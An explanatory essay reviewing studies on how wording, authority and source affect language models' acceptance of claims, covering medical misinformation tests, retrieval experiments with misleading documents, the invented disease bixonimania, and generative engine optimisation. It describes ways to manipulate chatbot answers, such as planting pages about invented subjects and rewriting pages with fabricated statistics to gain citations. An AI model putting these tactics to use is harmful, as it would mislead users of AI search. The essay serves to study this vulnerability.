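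Some evidence suggests that bold writing attracts human readers. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) measured how boldly 8,485 ICLR abstracts presented their findings by comparing each with 30 machine-written abstracts based on the same methods and results. Papers with bolder abstracts later received more citations and media attention, even after the researchers accounted for the peer reviews. This is a correlation, and the bolder papers may have differed in ways the reviews did not capture.

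Human judgments of language are also changing as more authors use chatbots to polish their English. In *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, Lepp and Smith (2025) report that computer science reviewers now treat a ChatGPT-like style as a clue to an author's background. Fluent prose can therefore count against writers if reviewers suspect they aren't native English speakers.

### Hedges and tone outside peer review

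Models also penalise hedges in short factual answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) asked five models to judge whether another model's answer to a question was correct, given a reference answer. The researchers added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to the answers being judged. GPT-4o accepted 92.7 per cent of one set of correct answers in neutral wording, 91.2 per cent with confident phrases and 73.7 per cent with uncertain ones. Smaller models generally reacted more strongly, but GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of these answers when they sounded uncertain.

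The phrasing barely affected human judges, whose accuracy was 87.3 per cent for neutral and confident answers and 87.0 per cent for uncertain ones, in a test with 100 answers of each kind. However, some of the phrases expressed strong uncertainty, and a model that rejects an answer beginning "I cannot provide a definitive answer" may be treating it as a refusal. All of these models are now old.

In reviewing and grading, a model has to assess quality. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, instead tested whether wording changes what a model accepts as fact. They took 3,462 facts and stated a false alternative to each in 19 ways. One false statement, that London is the capital of France, might come with "definitely" or "might", in the form of a question, in formal language or in the tone of an adult talking to a child. The model then answered two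 yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. The researchers used only facts that the model got right without the false statement, and calculated a context-following rate:

> CFR = C / (C + M)

C is the number of cases in which both answers matched the false statement, and M is the number in which both matched the model's prior knowledge. If C is 30 and M is 70, the model's rate is 30 per cent.

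Du and colleagues ranked the 19 wordings by influence for each of 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, then tested whether each wording's average rank differed from chance. Formal language, appeals to authority, commands such as "Remember that", emotional appeals, suppositions and child-directed speech ranked significantly higher than chance. Weak certainty ("might"), questions, counterfactuals and reports of someone else's belief ranked significantly lower. The rank of strong certainty ("definitely") did not differ significantly from chance. Here too, hedges reduced a statement's influence and boosters had no clear effect.

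The result for formal language fits the preference that Li, Cao and colleagues found in training. But formality can't be the whole explanation, because one of the most persuasive styles includes sentences like "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London". Informal language and social media style did not rank significantly below chance either. The ranks don't show how large the differences were. Larger Llama and Gemma models generally accepted fewer false statements, however they were worded.

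Some of the 19 wordings change the meaning as well as the style. "Suppose London is the capital of France" introduces a hypothetical, so a model can answer "London" without believing it. "The capital of France might be London" is a weaker claim than the plain version, so a model that still answers "Paris" has not necessarily judged the speaker less credible.

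## Medical falsehoods in hospital notes and in forum posts

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) compared how often language models accept medical falsehoods in hospital notes and in Reddit posts in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The models accepted 46.1 per cent of the falsehoods in hospital notes and 8.9 per cent of those from Reddit, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes in Mount Sinai's press release *Can Medical AI Lie?* that these models are influenced less by whether a claim is correct than by "how it is written".

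### Cold milk and other false advice

*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the three sets of texts behind these figures. The first set contained real discharge notes, the summaries that hospitals write when patients leave. Two doctors inserted one false recommendation into each note. The second contained 140 examples of misinformation that doctors chose from more than 760 forum posts. The third contained short invented cases, each with a false claim. Doctors had also checked these cases.

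One altered note included advice for a patient with bleeding from oesophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet, to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. The basic prompt, as quoted by Science-Based Medicine, asked the model to review a recommendation and say whether anything in it was medically incorrect. Several models found nothing wrong with the milk, which counted as accepting the falsehood. Girish Nadkarni, another leader of the study, told HCPLive that a patient who followed this advice instead of going to an emergency department could die.

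Across all three sets, the models accepted the falsehood in 50,108 of 158,000 basic prompts (31.7 per cent). This average depends on how many prompts came from each set, so the separate figures are more informative.

Published accounts give different sizes for the study. Mount Sinai reports nine models and more than a million prompts, while The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The two prompt counts may describe the same experiment. The researchers used 158,000 basic prompts and ten reworded versions of each, about 1.74 million in all. They asked two questions about each version, one on misinformation and one on faulty reasoning, and counting these separately gives about 3.48 million. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports 20 models and "more than 1 million prompts",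 which fits this explanation. The figure of nine models remains unexplained.

### Fallacies, model size and medical training

Each of the ten reworded versions introduced the claim with a different logical fallacy. Most of the fallacies reduced the models' acceptance of the claim or had no significant effect. An appeal to popularity, which said many people support the claim, reduced acceptance from 31.7 to 11.9 per cent. Only two fallacies increased acceptance. An appeal to authority, in which a senior clinician endorsed the claim, raised it to about 35 per cent, and a "slippery slope" warning about the consequences of ignoring the advice raised it to about 34. The appeal to authority increased acceptance for notes and vignettes but made little difference for Reddit posts.

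These versions changed the prompt but not the note or post, so they show how models respond to a user's framing, not to a document's style. The question may also have changed. In the examples Science-Based Medicine quotes, the basic prompt asks the model to look for errors, while the authority prompt asks whether it considers the statement correct. That difference alone could account for a change of three points.

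Smaller models did worse. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45 per cent of the falsehoods on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted fewer than 25 per cent. Gemma-3-4B-it accepted 63.6 per cent and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, accepted 10.6 per cent. Some models did not fit this pattern, notably gpt-oss-20B, which did very well for its size. Omar and colleagues, as quoted in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, conclude that safety seems to depend less on scale than on grounding in facts and safeguards suited to the context. Still, the difference between small and large models is substantial.

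Medical training did not help models reject falsehoods. Models trained for medicine accepted 30 to 55 per cent of them, according to DHInsights' *AI is susceptible to authoritative-sounding false health claims, just like humans* (2026). One of these models, MediPhi, appeared to accept none, but Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, explains that it refused to answer almost everything. To find out whether medical training itself does harm, researchers would have to compare each medical model with the general model it was built from. Otherwise, differences in size or safety training could explain the result.

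### Why the notes and posts are hard to compare

The gap between notes and posts is 37 percentage points, far larger than the effect of style in most of the experiments on retrieved passages. But the two sets contained different claims. Some news accounts obscure this difference. Science-Based Medicine describes the Reddit set as the same falsehoods in casual language, and Dennstädt writes of "the same or similar" ones.

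The examples in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* suggest that the falsehoods in the notes were harder to spot than those in the Reddit posts. Besides the cold milk, the false advice in the notes included avoiding citrus fruit before laboratory tests and dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. One of the Reddit claims was about rectal garlic. A model could judge the garlic claim less credible than the citrus claim based on content alone, regardless of register.

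The Reddit myths were also circulating before the study. One was that taking Tylenol during pregnancy causes autism, and a model's training data probably includes many articles disputing it. The doctors made up the false recommendations in the notes, so there was less reason for anyone to have refuted them. A false recommendation in a discharge note is also surrounded by genuine medical information, whereas a forum post may contain little except the myth.

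Even with identical claims, models might give more weight to a discharge note because it comes from a hospital, whatever its wording.

Because every prompt contained a falsehood, a model that called every Reddit post false would get a perfect score on that set, even if it would also have rejected sound advice. The low acceptance rate for posts could reflect good medical judgment or indiscriminate distrust of forums.

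The vignettes are evidence against the idea that clinical prose alone makes a claim convincing to models. Doctors wrote them, yet under the basic prompt models accepted few of their falsehoods and were misled more often by the notes. But the vignettes contained a different set of claims, so this comparison has the same weakness.

Models may still be unsafe with such texts despite the low rate. An earlier Mount Sinai study, reported by Medical Economics (2025), tested six models on 300 doctor-written vignettes that each contained one false detail, such as an invented disease or laboratory value. Without a safety prompt, the models repeated or elaborated on the detail in up to 83 per cent of cases. They may do much better when prompted to look for errors.

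The results of the 2026 study are compatible with Klang's conclusion. But they could look much the same if wording had no effect and the falsehoods in the notes were harder for models to recognise.

### What a matched test would need

A better test would put the cold-milk advice into both a discharge note and a forum post, with similar length and surrounding detail. It would do the same with a correct recommendation, to check whether models reject false claims specifically or forum posts in general. Swapping the stated sources while keeping the text the same would separate the effect of wording from that of institutional authority. The falsehoods should preferably be new, so that the models' training data doesn't contain refutations of them.

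In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) kept each false medical claim the same while changing who made it, what evidence they cited and when in the conversation they raised it. When users made the claim in their first message, five open models endorsed it 2.0 per cent of the time for a layperson and 2.9 per cent for a physician. When users instead challenged a correct answer the model had already given, the rates rose to 5.1 and 9.0 per cent.

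The choice of question affected the results far more than the choice of model. For claims in the first message, Ping and colleagues estimate that the odds of a model giving in were about 67 times as high on a question where models often gave in as on an average question. The odds for a model that often gave in were only 3.2 times those for an average model. Two sets of claims could therefore produce very different acceptance rates even if register had no effect.

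Authority had a much larger effect in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026), which added a sentence naming a wrong answer to exam questions. GPT-5.4's rate of choosing that answer rose by 71 percentage points when the sentence came from an authority, 53 when it came from a neutral source and 4 when it came from a patient. The gap suggests that the source matters, but each question was paired with only one type of source, so differences between the questions could also have contributed.

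A supporting argument can matter more than a professional title. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), the share of correct answers that GPT-4o changed to wrong ones rose from 1.2 to 3.8 per cent with professional authority alone, and to 31.2 per cent with a plausible but fabricated clinical opinion. Clinical prose usually includes more reasoning than a forum post, so a test comparing the two styles would have to give both versions the same argument.

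*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) shows how to construct much of the material for comparing medical claims across writing styles. The researchers took 500 exam questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write versions of them in textbook prose, a patient's words, the abbreviated style of a clinical note and casual internet language. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell right answers from wrong ones in the textbook versions.

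In four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the probe scored a right answer above a wrong one about 78 per cent of the time in textbook prose. That rate was 9.5 percentage points lower on average in the other registers, and it was lowest in clinical notes for every model. Small models might therefore miss errors in notes because the shorthand is harder to judge, rather than because they trust it more. The probe cannot distinguish between these explanations, since it compares right and wrong answers within one register and would not detect a general tendency to accept whatever a note contains.

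Rewriting a text in another style can also remove facts. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 exam cases in a clinical voice and two patient voices, then used an automatic check to confirm that the original facts were still there. Twelve open models averaged 63.5 per cent accuracy with the clinical voice and 54.6 and 53.1 per cent with the patient voices.

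In one case, "no hallucinations" in the clinical version became a patient's remark about not seeing "phantoms or spirits". Eight of 11 models chose the correct diagnosis, Pick's disease, from the clinical version, but eight chose Lewy body dementia, which is associated with visual hallucinations, from the patient version. The patient versions were also more than twice as long and often included new details, so Singh and colleagues do not claim that register alone caused the drop in accuracy. Before testing whether models trust one version more, researchers would have to check that the models understand both equally well.

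### When the model also has accurate evidence

Omar and colleagues tested one text at a time, but a search assistant usually reads several. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested models with accurate and misleading documents on 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about treatments for other conditions, such as duct tape for warts. Some documents were real web pages that human assessors had judged helpful or harmful, and others were misleading texts that a language model had written. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 reached the correct conclusion when the question was neutral.

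| Document given to GPT-4.1 | COVID-19 questions (%) | Other health questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 88.9 |
| Accurate web page | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Misleading web page | 70.3 | 37.7 |
| Misleading web page, paraphrased by a model | 83.4 | 62.9 |
| Accurate web page with its claims reversed | 78.8 | 34.5 |
| False document written from scratch | 19.2 | 4.4 |

Without documents, GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both sets of questions, but misleading pages hurt its performance much less on the COVID-19 questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that models have seen more misinformation about COVID-19 and have been trained more to resist it. The same could be true of well-known Reddit myths.

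The reversed pages offer a rough test of Klang's claim, because they presumably kept much of the original style. If only style mattered, GPT-4.1 should have followed the accurate and reversed pages equally often. On the other health questions, it reached the conclusion the accurate pages supported 98.2 per cent of the time, but the reversed pages led it away from the correct conclusion only 65.5 per cent of the time. Correctness seems to matter, at least on questions the model can already answer. However, some reversed pages may have contradicted themselves, which would also have made them less convincing.

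Polished prose did not always make misinformation more persuasive. On the other health questions, all six models did better with machine paraphrases of misleading pages than with the originals. But the paraphrases may have weakened some claims, and they were spread slightly differently across the questions.

The false documents written from scratch misled models most. Amirshahi and colleagues attribute this partly to the documents' fluent, confident writing. But the model that wrote them was given the question and the wrong answer to support, so the documents probably addressed the question more directly than ordinary web pages do. Wan and colleagues found that this kind of relevance strongly affects which passage a model follows.

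Accurate evidence alongside the false documents gave partial protection. On the other health questions, when the user's wording leaned towards the truth, GPT-4.1 was correct 1.7 per cent of the time with one of these false documents alone. Adding an accurate page raised this to 39.1 per cent when it came first and 45.0 per cent when it came second. GPT-4.1 was correct every time with eight accurate passages and two false ones, but 4.35 per cent of the time when those proportions were reversed.

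A real search system might not supply that many accurate passages. When a standard ranking program chose the ten passages from all the documents, an average of more than nine were machine-written misinformation, and GPT-4.1 correctly answered only 13.0 per cent of the neutral questions on other treatments.

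## Tests on live chatbots and AI search engines

Amirshahi and colleagues chose which documents their models could read, but public chatbots search a web that anyone can add to. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, put a made-up disease called bixonimania on the web. It supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. She invented it to show her students, most of whom work or study in health care, how a chatbot could present a loose mention on the web as medical fact.

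### Bixonimania

Her team published two blog posts and then two preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. This account comes from Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in Nature by Chris Stokel-Walker. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 26 April and described a program that recognised the disease in photographs with 92 per cent accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 6 May and described a randomised trial in which people spent up to twelve hours a day under a blue lamp.

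Both read like medical papers, with ethics approval and a section on limitations, but they are full of jokes. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". The funding came from a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, and the first paper's acknowledgements include a professor who provided the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. Its results section calls the 92 per cent figure impressive because "this entire paper is made up". The second paper describes its recruits as "fifty made-up individuals".

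In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said it was caused by "excessive exposure to blue light", and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these replies were to questions that named bixonimania, while others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

The disease then entered the medical literature. In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra reported on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (2024), published in the journal *Cureus*. The article called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and said that research on its mechanism was under way. The editor-in-chief retracted it on 30 March 2026. The *Retraction* (2026) cites three irrelevant references, including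 one to a fictitious disease, and notes that Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra disagreed with the decision. Eleven days later, the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, now headed *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), citing "fabricated and non-authentic content".

Osmanovic Thunström believes that the *Cureus* article made chatbots treat the disease as more real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing answers from before and after November 2024.

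### Academic form or a lack of competing text

In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she chose a fake university and a fake researcher because universities and researchers rank highly as sources of information. She had expected the preprints to be filtered out and was surprised at how seriously the models took them.

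*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* uses the term "clinical language shielding" for the general idea that medical terms and references lead readers to judge the language instead of the claim. Its evidence from language models is Omar and colleagues' study, in which the hospital notes and the forum posts contained different claims.

The dates also suggest that academic form is not the whole explanation. The second preprint appeared after all the April replies. The first was online for only the last five days of that month, so any reply before then must have relied on the blog posts. Osmanovic Thunström noticed that chatbots picked up the blogs too, which she had not expected because there were so few mentions. Replies this quick probably came from live searches, because training and releasing a new model takes much longer.

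Apart from the blogs and the preprints, almost nothing on the web mentioned bixonimania. No doctor had written that it does not exist, since nobody had heard of it. So a model that ignored style completely would probably have given the same answer when asked what bixonimania was.

The chatbots' responses to symptoms support this explanation. When Osmanovic Thunström described red or pink eyelids without naming a disease, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, which are covered by a great deal of real medical text. They brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen, and even then they put other conditions first. The preprints had the same academic form whether a question named the disease or only described symptoms, but the amount of competing text differed. However, a question that names a disease also implies that the disease exists,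 so the amount of text was not the only difference.

If chatbots use style to judge sources, they used it badly here. A medical paper with a cartoonish list of colleagues in its acknowledgments sounds wrong, whatever it claims. But some of the warning signs were factual rather than stylistic, most obviously the statement that the paper was made up. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that explicit warnings on training documents did little to stop models from learning plausible falsehoods.

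It is also unclear how much of the papers the chatbots read. The only oddity in the first preprint's abstract is that it defines blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red. The second abstract mentions skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. A search assistant that saw only the abstracts would have needed some knowledge of physics or dermatology to notice anything wrong, and it would have missed the references to starships. The *Cureus* article shows that people could miss them too.

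Researchers could separate the two explanations by inventing several diseases and describing some in papers and others in forum posts, with and without pages disputing them. They could do this on a closed copy of the web, where no patient would come across the results.

### Generative engine optimisation

Website owners have a commercial reason to care how AI search engines choose sources. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means editing web pages so that these systems cite them more or give them more space. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues introduced the term and ran the first large test in *GEO* (2023).

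The researchers collected 10,000 questions, kept 1,000 for testing, and saved the text of the top five Google results for each. GPT-3.5 then wrote an answer from the five pages and cited them. For each question, the researchers picked one page at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again with the other four pages unchanged.

Their main measure of visibility is the share of the answer that cites a page, with more weight on earlier sentences:

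> visibility of page c = Σ (words in sentence × e^(−position / n)) / total words in the answer

The sum covers the sentences that cite the page, and n is the number of sentences in the answer. When a sentence cites several pages, each page gets an equal share of its words. In a ten-sentence answer, each sentence counts about 10 per cent less than the one before it. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that those for an answer's source pages add up to 100 per cent. Five equally visible pages would get 20 per cent each.

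| Edit to the page | Visibility | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | |
| Quotations added | 27.2 | +41 |
| Statistics added | 25.2 | +31 |
| More fluent prose | 24.7 | +28 |
| Sources cited | 24.6 | +27 |
| Technical terms added | 22.7 | +18 |
| Simpler language | 22.0 | +14 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10 |
| Unusual words added | 20.5 | +6 |
| More keywords from the question | 17.7 | −8 |

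Three of the four best edits added evidence or what looked like evidence. In one published example, the edit added a reference to an "International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", which appears to be invented, to a page on Swiss chocolate. In another, it added "a staggering 70%" increase over the last decade to a page about robots. Aggarwal and colleagues describe such edits as adding no substantial new information. But the 70 per cent figure would be substantial new information to a reader who believed it, so the gains from these edits are weak evidence about the effect of style.

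The fluency edit is the best test of style here, and it produced a gain of 28 per cent. Aggarwal and colleagues found no significant improvement from an authoritative tone, and they suggest that the systems were already somewhat robust to persuasive writing. The tone did better on their second measure, in which GPT-3.5 rated how prominent and influential each page was in the answer. It ranked third on that measure, behind quotations and statistics.

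The benefit of fluency depended on the other pages staying as they were. When the researchers rewrote all five pages for fluency, the average change in visibility at each Google rank was between a 4.4 per cent loss and a 5.2 per cent gain. This is roughly what one would expect when pages compete for a fixed amount of space. But adding citations to all five pages reduced the top Google result's visibility by 30.3 per cent and increased the fifth's by 115.1 per cent.

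Aggarwal and colleagues also tested some of the edits on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine. From a baseline of 24.1, adding quotations raised visibility to 29.1, adding statistics raised it to 26.2, and adding extra keywords lowered it to 21.9. All three edits change more than style.

All of these figures are dated. The main experiment used GPT-3.5, which is many generations old, and gave it every page directly, so the results cannot show whether better prose helps a page turn up in a search.

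### Later tests of GEO

In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-picked edits with learned ones. For each question, their system, AutoGEO, had a language model explain why some pages behind the answer were the most visible and others the least. It then merged thousands of these explanations into a list of rules, and a model rewrote pages to follow them. On newer models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the rewrites improved visibility by 35.99 per cent on average. The best rules differed between models and between subjects.

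This result confirms that rewriting a page can still affect how much of an answer comes from it. It doesn't show that style is the reason, because following the rules could also change a page's content and structure, although part of the training rewarded rewrites that kept the original meaning. As in the 2023 experiment, each model received five pages and could not search for others.

However, C-SEO Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Puerto and colleagues, found most such methods ineffective or even harmful, while conventional search engine optimisation still worked.

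The disagreement may come partly from differences in what each test allowed. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanity's Last Choice* that one method may only add a short phrase while another rewrites the whole page, so a higher score can reflect greater freedom to edit instead of a better method. They propose recording which part of a page an edit changes, what it does to that part and which signal it targets. For example, making the tone authoritative changes a page's wording and adding a citation changes its attribution, though both are meant to make the page look credible. They classify AutoGEO as changing wording, information, structure and attribution at once.

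They propose a standard and report no new measurements. Still, their scheme would let researchers test how much of a GEO method's benefit remains when the method may change only the wording, which the published averages don't show.

### Comparing pages of the same website

Advice for website owners now focuses on features such as lists of frequently asked questions, summary boxes and named authors. Chen and Koudas (2026) tested this advice on commercial systems with web search in *What Drives AI Citations?*. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity questions about American home internet every day for 90 days, ending in September 2026. The 651 questions produced 143,249 answers with 396,188 citations.

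A simple comparison of pages with and without FAQs could be badly misleading, because popular websites differ from obscure ones in many ways. Suppose there are only two websites, a large internet provider and a small blog, with ten pages each:

| Website | Pages with FAQs | Average citations | Pages without FAQs | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large provider | 8 | 100 | 2 | 110 |
| Small blog | 2 | 10 | 8 | 15 |
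| Both together | 10 | 82 | 10 | 34 |

Across all the websites combined, pages with FAQs get more than twice as many citations as pages without them. But on each website, the pages with FAQs do slightly worse. The combined figures favor FAQs only because most pages with FAQs belong to the provider, which chatbots cite often for other reasons. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

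Chen and Koudas avoided the problem by comparing each page only with others on the same website. Their model gives every website its own baseline:

> log₂(1 + citations of a page) = website's baseline + effects of the page's features + remainder

Anything that all of a website's pages share, such as its fame or its owner, goes into the baseline and can't make a feature look useful. The results for the popular advice changed completely:

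| Feature | Across websites (% more citations) | Within websites (% more citations) |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1 | −3.4 |
| Summary box | +20.9 | +6.9 |
| Named author | +14.9 | −4.6 |
| Schema.org markup (labels for search engines) | +7.5 | −5.3 |
| Faster page (one standard deviation) | +11.7 | −1.1 |

Every figure in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second is. FAQ blocks appeared on 43 per cent of pages on the most-cited quarter of websites but only 23 per cent of pages on the least-cited quarter, much as in the invented example. The same pattern appeared in a second set of questions, about small business-software companies.

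Among pages on the same website, those that matched people's questions more closely still had more citations. An increase of one standard deviation in how closely a page's best paragraph matched a question was associated with 15.5 per cent more citations, and a similar increase for the title with 14.1 per cent more. This agrees with Wan and colleagues' experiment, in which edits for relevance helped but edits for style did not.

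These results are associations, since pages on one website can still differ in ways the researchers did not measure. The researchers also used small, cheap models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, through the companies' APIs, and other models may choose differently.

The study does not test prose style either, since none of its 14 page features measures tone, spelling or register. Its method might hide an effect of style, because a website's pages often share a house style, which would then be part of the baseline. Studying register this way would require websites that publish in several registers, such as a newspaper with both news reports and a readers' forum.

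Chen and Koudas's figures on change over time do, though, put a rough limit on any constant advantage from style. They divided the 90 days into two-week periods and measured how much of the variation between pages of the same website carried over from one period to another. For ChatGPT, 40 per cent carried over after two weeks but only 14 per cent after ten, compared with 29 per cent for Gemini and zero for Perplexity after ten weeks. A page's prose rarely changes much in ten weeks, so if good style gave a page a constant advantage over others on the same website, that advantage could hardly account for more of the variation than the ten-week figures. Style could still matter more in combination with something that changes, such as the other pages in the search results.

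### Being retrieved, cited and believed

Polished prose might help a page at three separate stages, by making a search system more likely to retrieve it, the model more likely to cite it, and the model more likely to accept its claims.

Pages seem to go uncited mostly because the system's search doesn't retrieve them. Chen and Koudas repeated their questions through an interface that let them see each system's searches. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. Whether a page was retrieved explained 32 per cent of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, compared with 2.8 per cent for the page features. ChatGPT also rewrote each question into new searches every time, and the pages it found were rarely those that Google or Bing returned. Better prose could help a page get retrieved if the search system scored fluent text more highly, as some retrievers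 do in the laboratory. But no one seems to have changed only the style of pages on the open web and recorded whether a commercial system retrieved them more often.

The GEO experiments mostly concern the second stage, since they start with pages the model has already received. Fluency helped GPT-3.5 at this stage, possibly because clear sentences are easier to reuse and not because the model trusted them more.

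Citation is also a poor measure of belief. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the Harwick footbridge as follows:

> A forum user says that the bridge closed on 5 May, but the council's records and the inspection report both give 3 March.

If the first half links to the forum post, the post gains visibility by Aggarwal and colleagues' main measure, even though the chatbot has rejected the post's date. A rewrite that makes a false page more visible might therefore not spread the falsehood, or might draw attention to the error.

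A claim can also reach an answer without any citation. In Chen and Koudas's data, 46 per cent of ChatGPT's brand mentions had no supporting page. The model often named brands from its training data and also included those names in its searches. In controlled experiments on models behind two of the systems, changing the brand names changed how the models ranked products, even when the facts about the products were identical. This resembles the effect of named sources more than any effect of style.

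Of these cases, only bixonimania directly concerns belief, because the chatbots described the disease as real. It is also the only case with no comparison between writing styles.

### Style, repetition and gaps in the web

Nobody has yet shown that style alone can manipulate a live system. The nearest result is the gain from fluent prose in 2023, but that test used an imitation of a search engine running on GPT-3.5, and the gain mostly vanished when the competing pages were fluent too. Style might still have an effect, since nobody has run the right experiment. But if the effect were large and easy to exploit, an authoritative tone would probably have done better in the 2023 test, when models were much weaker.

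The evidence for repetition is stronger but comes from laboratory tests. A repeated table outweighed a government source for every model Schuster and colleagues tested. A search engine may remove duplicates before a model sees them, so the effect on a live system could be smaller. The bixonimania case provides little evidence about repetition, because Osmanovic Thunström deliberately avoided anything like a mass campaign.

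The tactic shown most clearly to work on live systems is filling a gap in the web. A few blog posts and two papers changed what three of the best-known chatbots told people about a word. Pages about an invented name also match a search for that name perfectly, with no competing pages, so they have the relevance that Chen and Koudas found to matter.

This approach has limits that style and repetition might not have. It works best on people who ask about the invented thing by name. When people only described their symptoms, the chatbots mentioned bixonimania late, if at all. The lack of other information also ends once somebody writes about the hoax. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page, and a search for the word will find articles explaining that the disease is fake. The greater risk may be with real but obscure subjects, such as a rare disease or a small company, where a chatbot could find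 only a handful of pages and nobody has a reason to check them.

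## Whether a model should treat style as evidence

When somebody asks a language model about a rare disease or a small company, its search may find only two pages, both anonymous, that contradict each other. If people who write carefully also tend to check their facts, the better-written page is more likely to be right, and a model that ignored the writing would miss useful information. How useful it is depends on how strongly good writing correlates with accuracy.

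### The argument from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how far a new piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds:

> odds that a claim is true after seeing a cue = odds before × P(cue | true) / P(cue | false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the cue is when the claim is true than when it is false. A ratio above 1 should make a reader more confident in the claim, a ratio below 1 should make them less confident, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave their confidence unchanged.

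Suppose 80 per cent of true claims are well written, compared with 40 per cent of false ones. The likelihood ratio for good writing is then 80/40, or 2. A reader who starts with even odds should move to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. Bad writing has a ratio of 20/60, or one third, and should lower the probability to 25 per cent.

Style should matter much less to a reader who already knows a lot. If a model gives a claim only a 1 per cent chance of being true, good writing raises that to about 2 per cent. So the argument for using style is strongest on obscure subjects, where a model also has the fewest other ways to catch a mistake.

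These figures are invented, and the real ratio surely varies with the kind of text. For news it may be close to 1. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in quality-filter scores between reliable and unreliable outlets, although these scores are a crude measure of good writing.

The ratio can also change over time. Language models can now polish almost any text, true or false. The second row of this table assumes that they polish nearly everything:

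| | True claims that are well written (%) | False claims that are well written (%) | Chance that a well-written claim is true (%) | Chance that a badly written claim is true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machine polish | 80 | 40 | 67 | 25 |
| After machine polish | 95 | 90 | 51 | 33 |

*Invented figures, with equal numbers of true and false claims.*

Good writing is now almost no evidence that a claim is true. Bad writing still lowers the probability to 33 per cent, but only 7.5 per cent of claims are badly written, down from 40 per cent. A reader who believed every well-written claim and rejected the rest would previously have been right 70 per cent of the time, but would now be right 52.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

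Bad writing could even become evidence that a claim is true. If everyone who spreads falsehoods uses a chatbot, while some honest witnesses still type in a hurry on their phones, writing mistakes might appear in 5 per cent of true claims and 2 per cent of false ones. If true and false claims were equally common, a badly written claim would then have a 71 per cent chance of being true.

This is a problem for models because much of their training text predates chatbots. A model that learned the old ratio of 2 would be 67 per cent confident in claims that are now true 51 per cent of the time.

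### When the source is known

Good writing may correlate with truth only because more accurate sources also tend to write better. Suppose a newspaper and a forum each publish 600 claims. The newspaper gets 500 right and the forum 100. The newspaper writes 90 per cent of its claims well and the forum 30 per cent, and neither writes its true claims any better than its false ones.

| Source | Well written: true / total | Chance of truth (%) | Badly written: true / total | Chance of truth (%) |
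|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 450 / 540 | 83 | 50 / 60 | 83 |
| Forum | 30 / 180 | 17 | 70 / 420 | 17 |
| Both together | 480 / 720 | 67 | 120 / 480 | 25 |

The bottom row has the same 67 and 25 per cent as before, so style is useful to a reader who doesn't know where a claim came from. But once the reader knows the source, style adds nothing. Philosophers call this screening off, a term they owe to Hans Reichenbach. In symbols:

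> P(true | source, style) = P(true | source)

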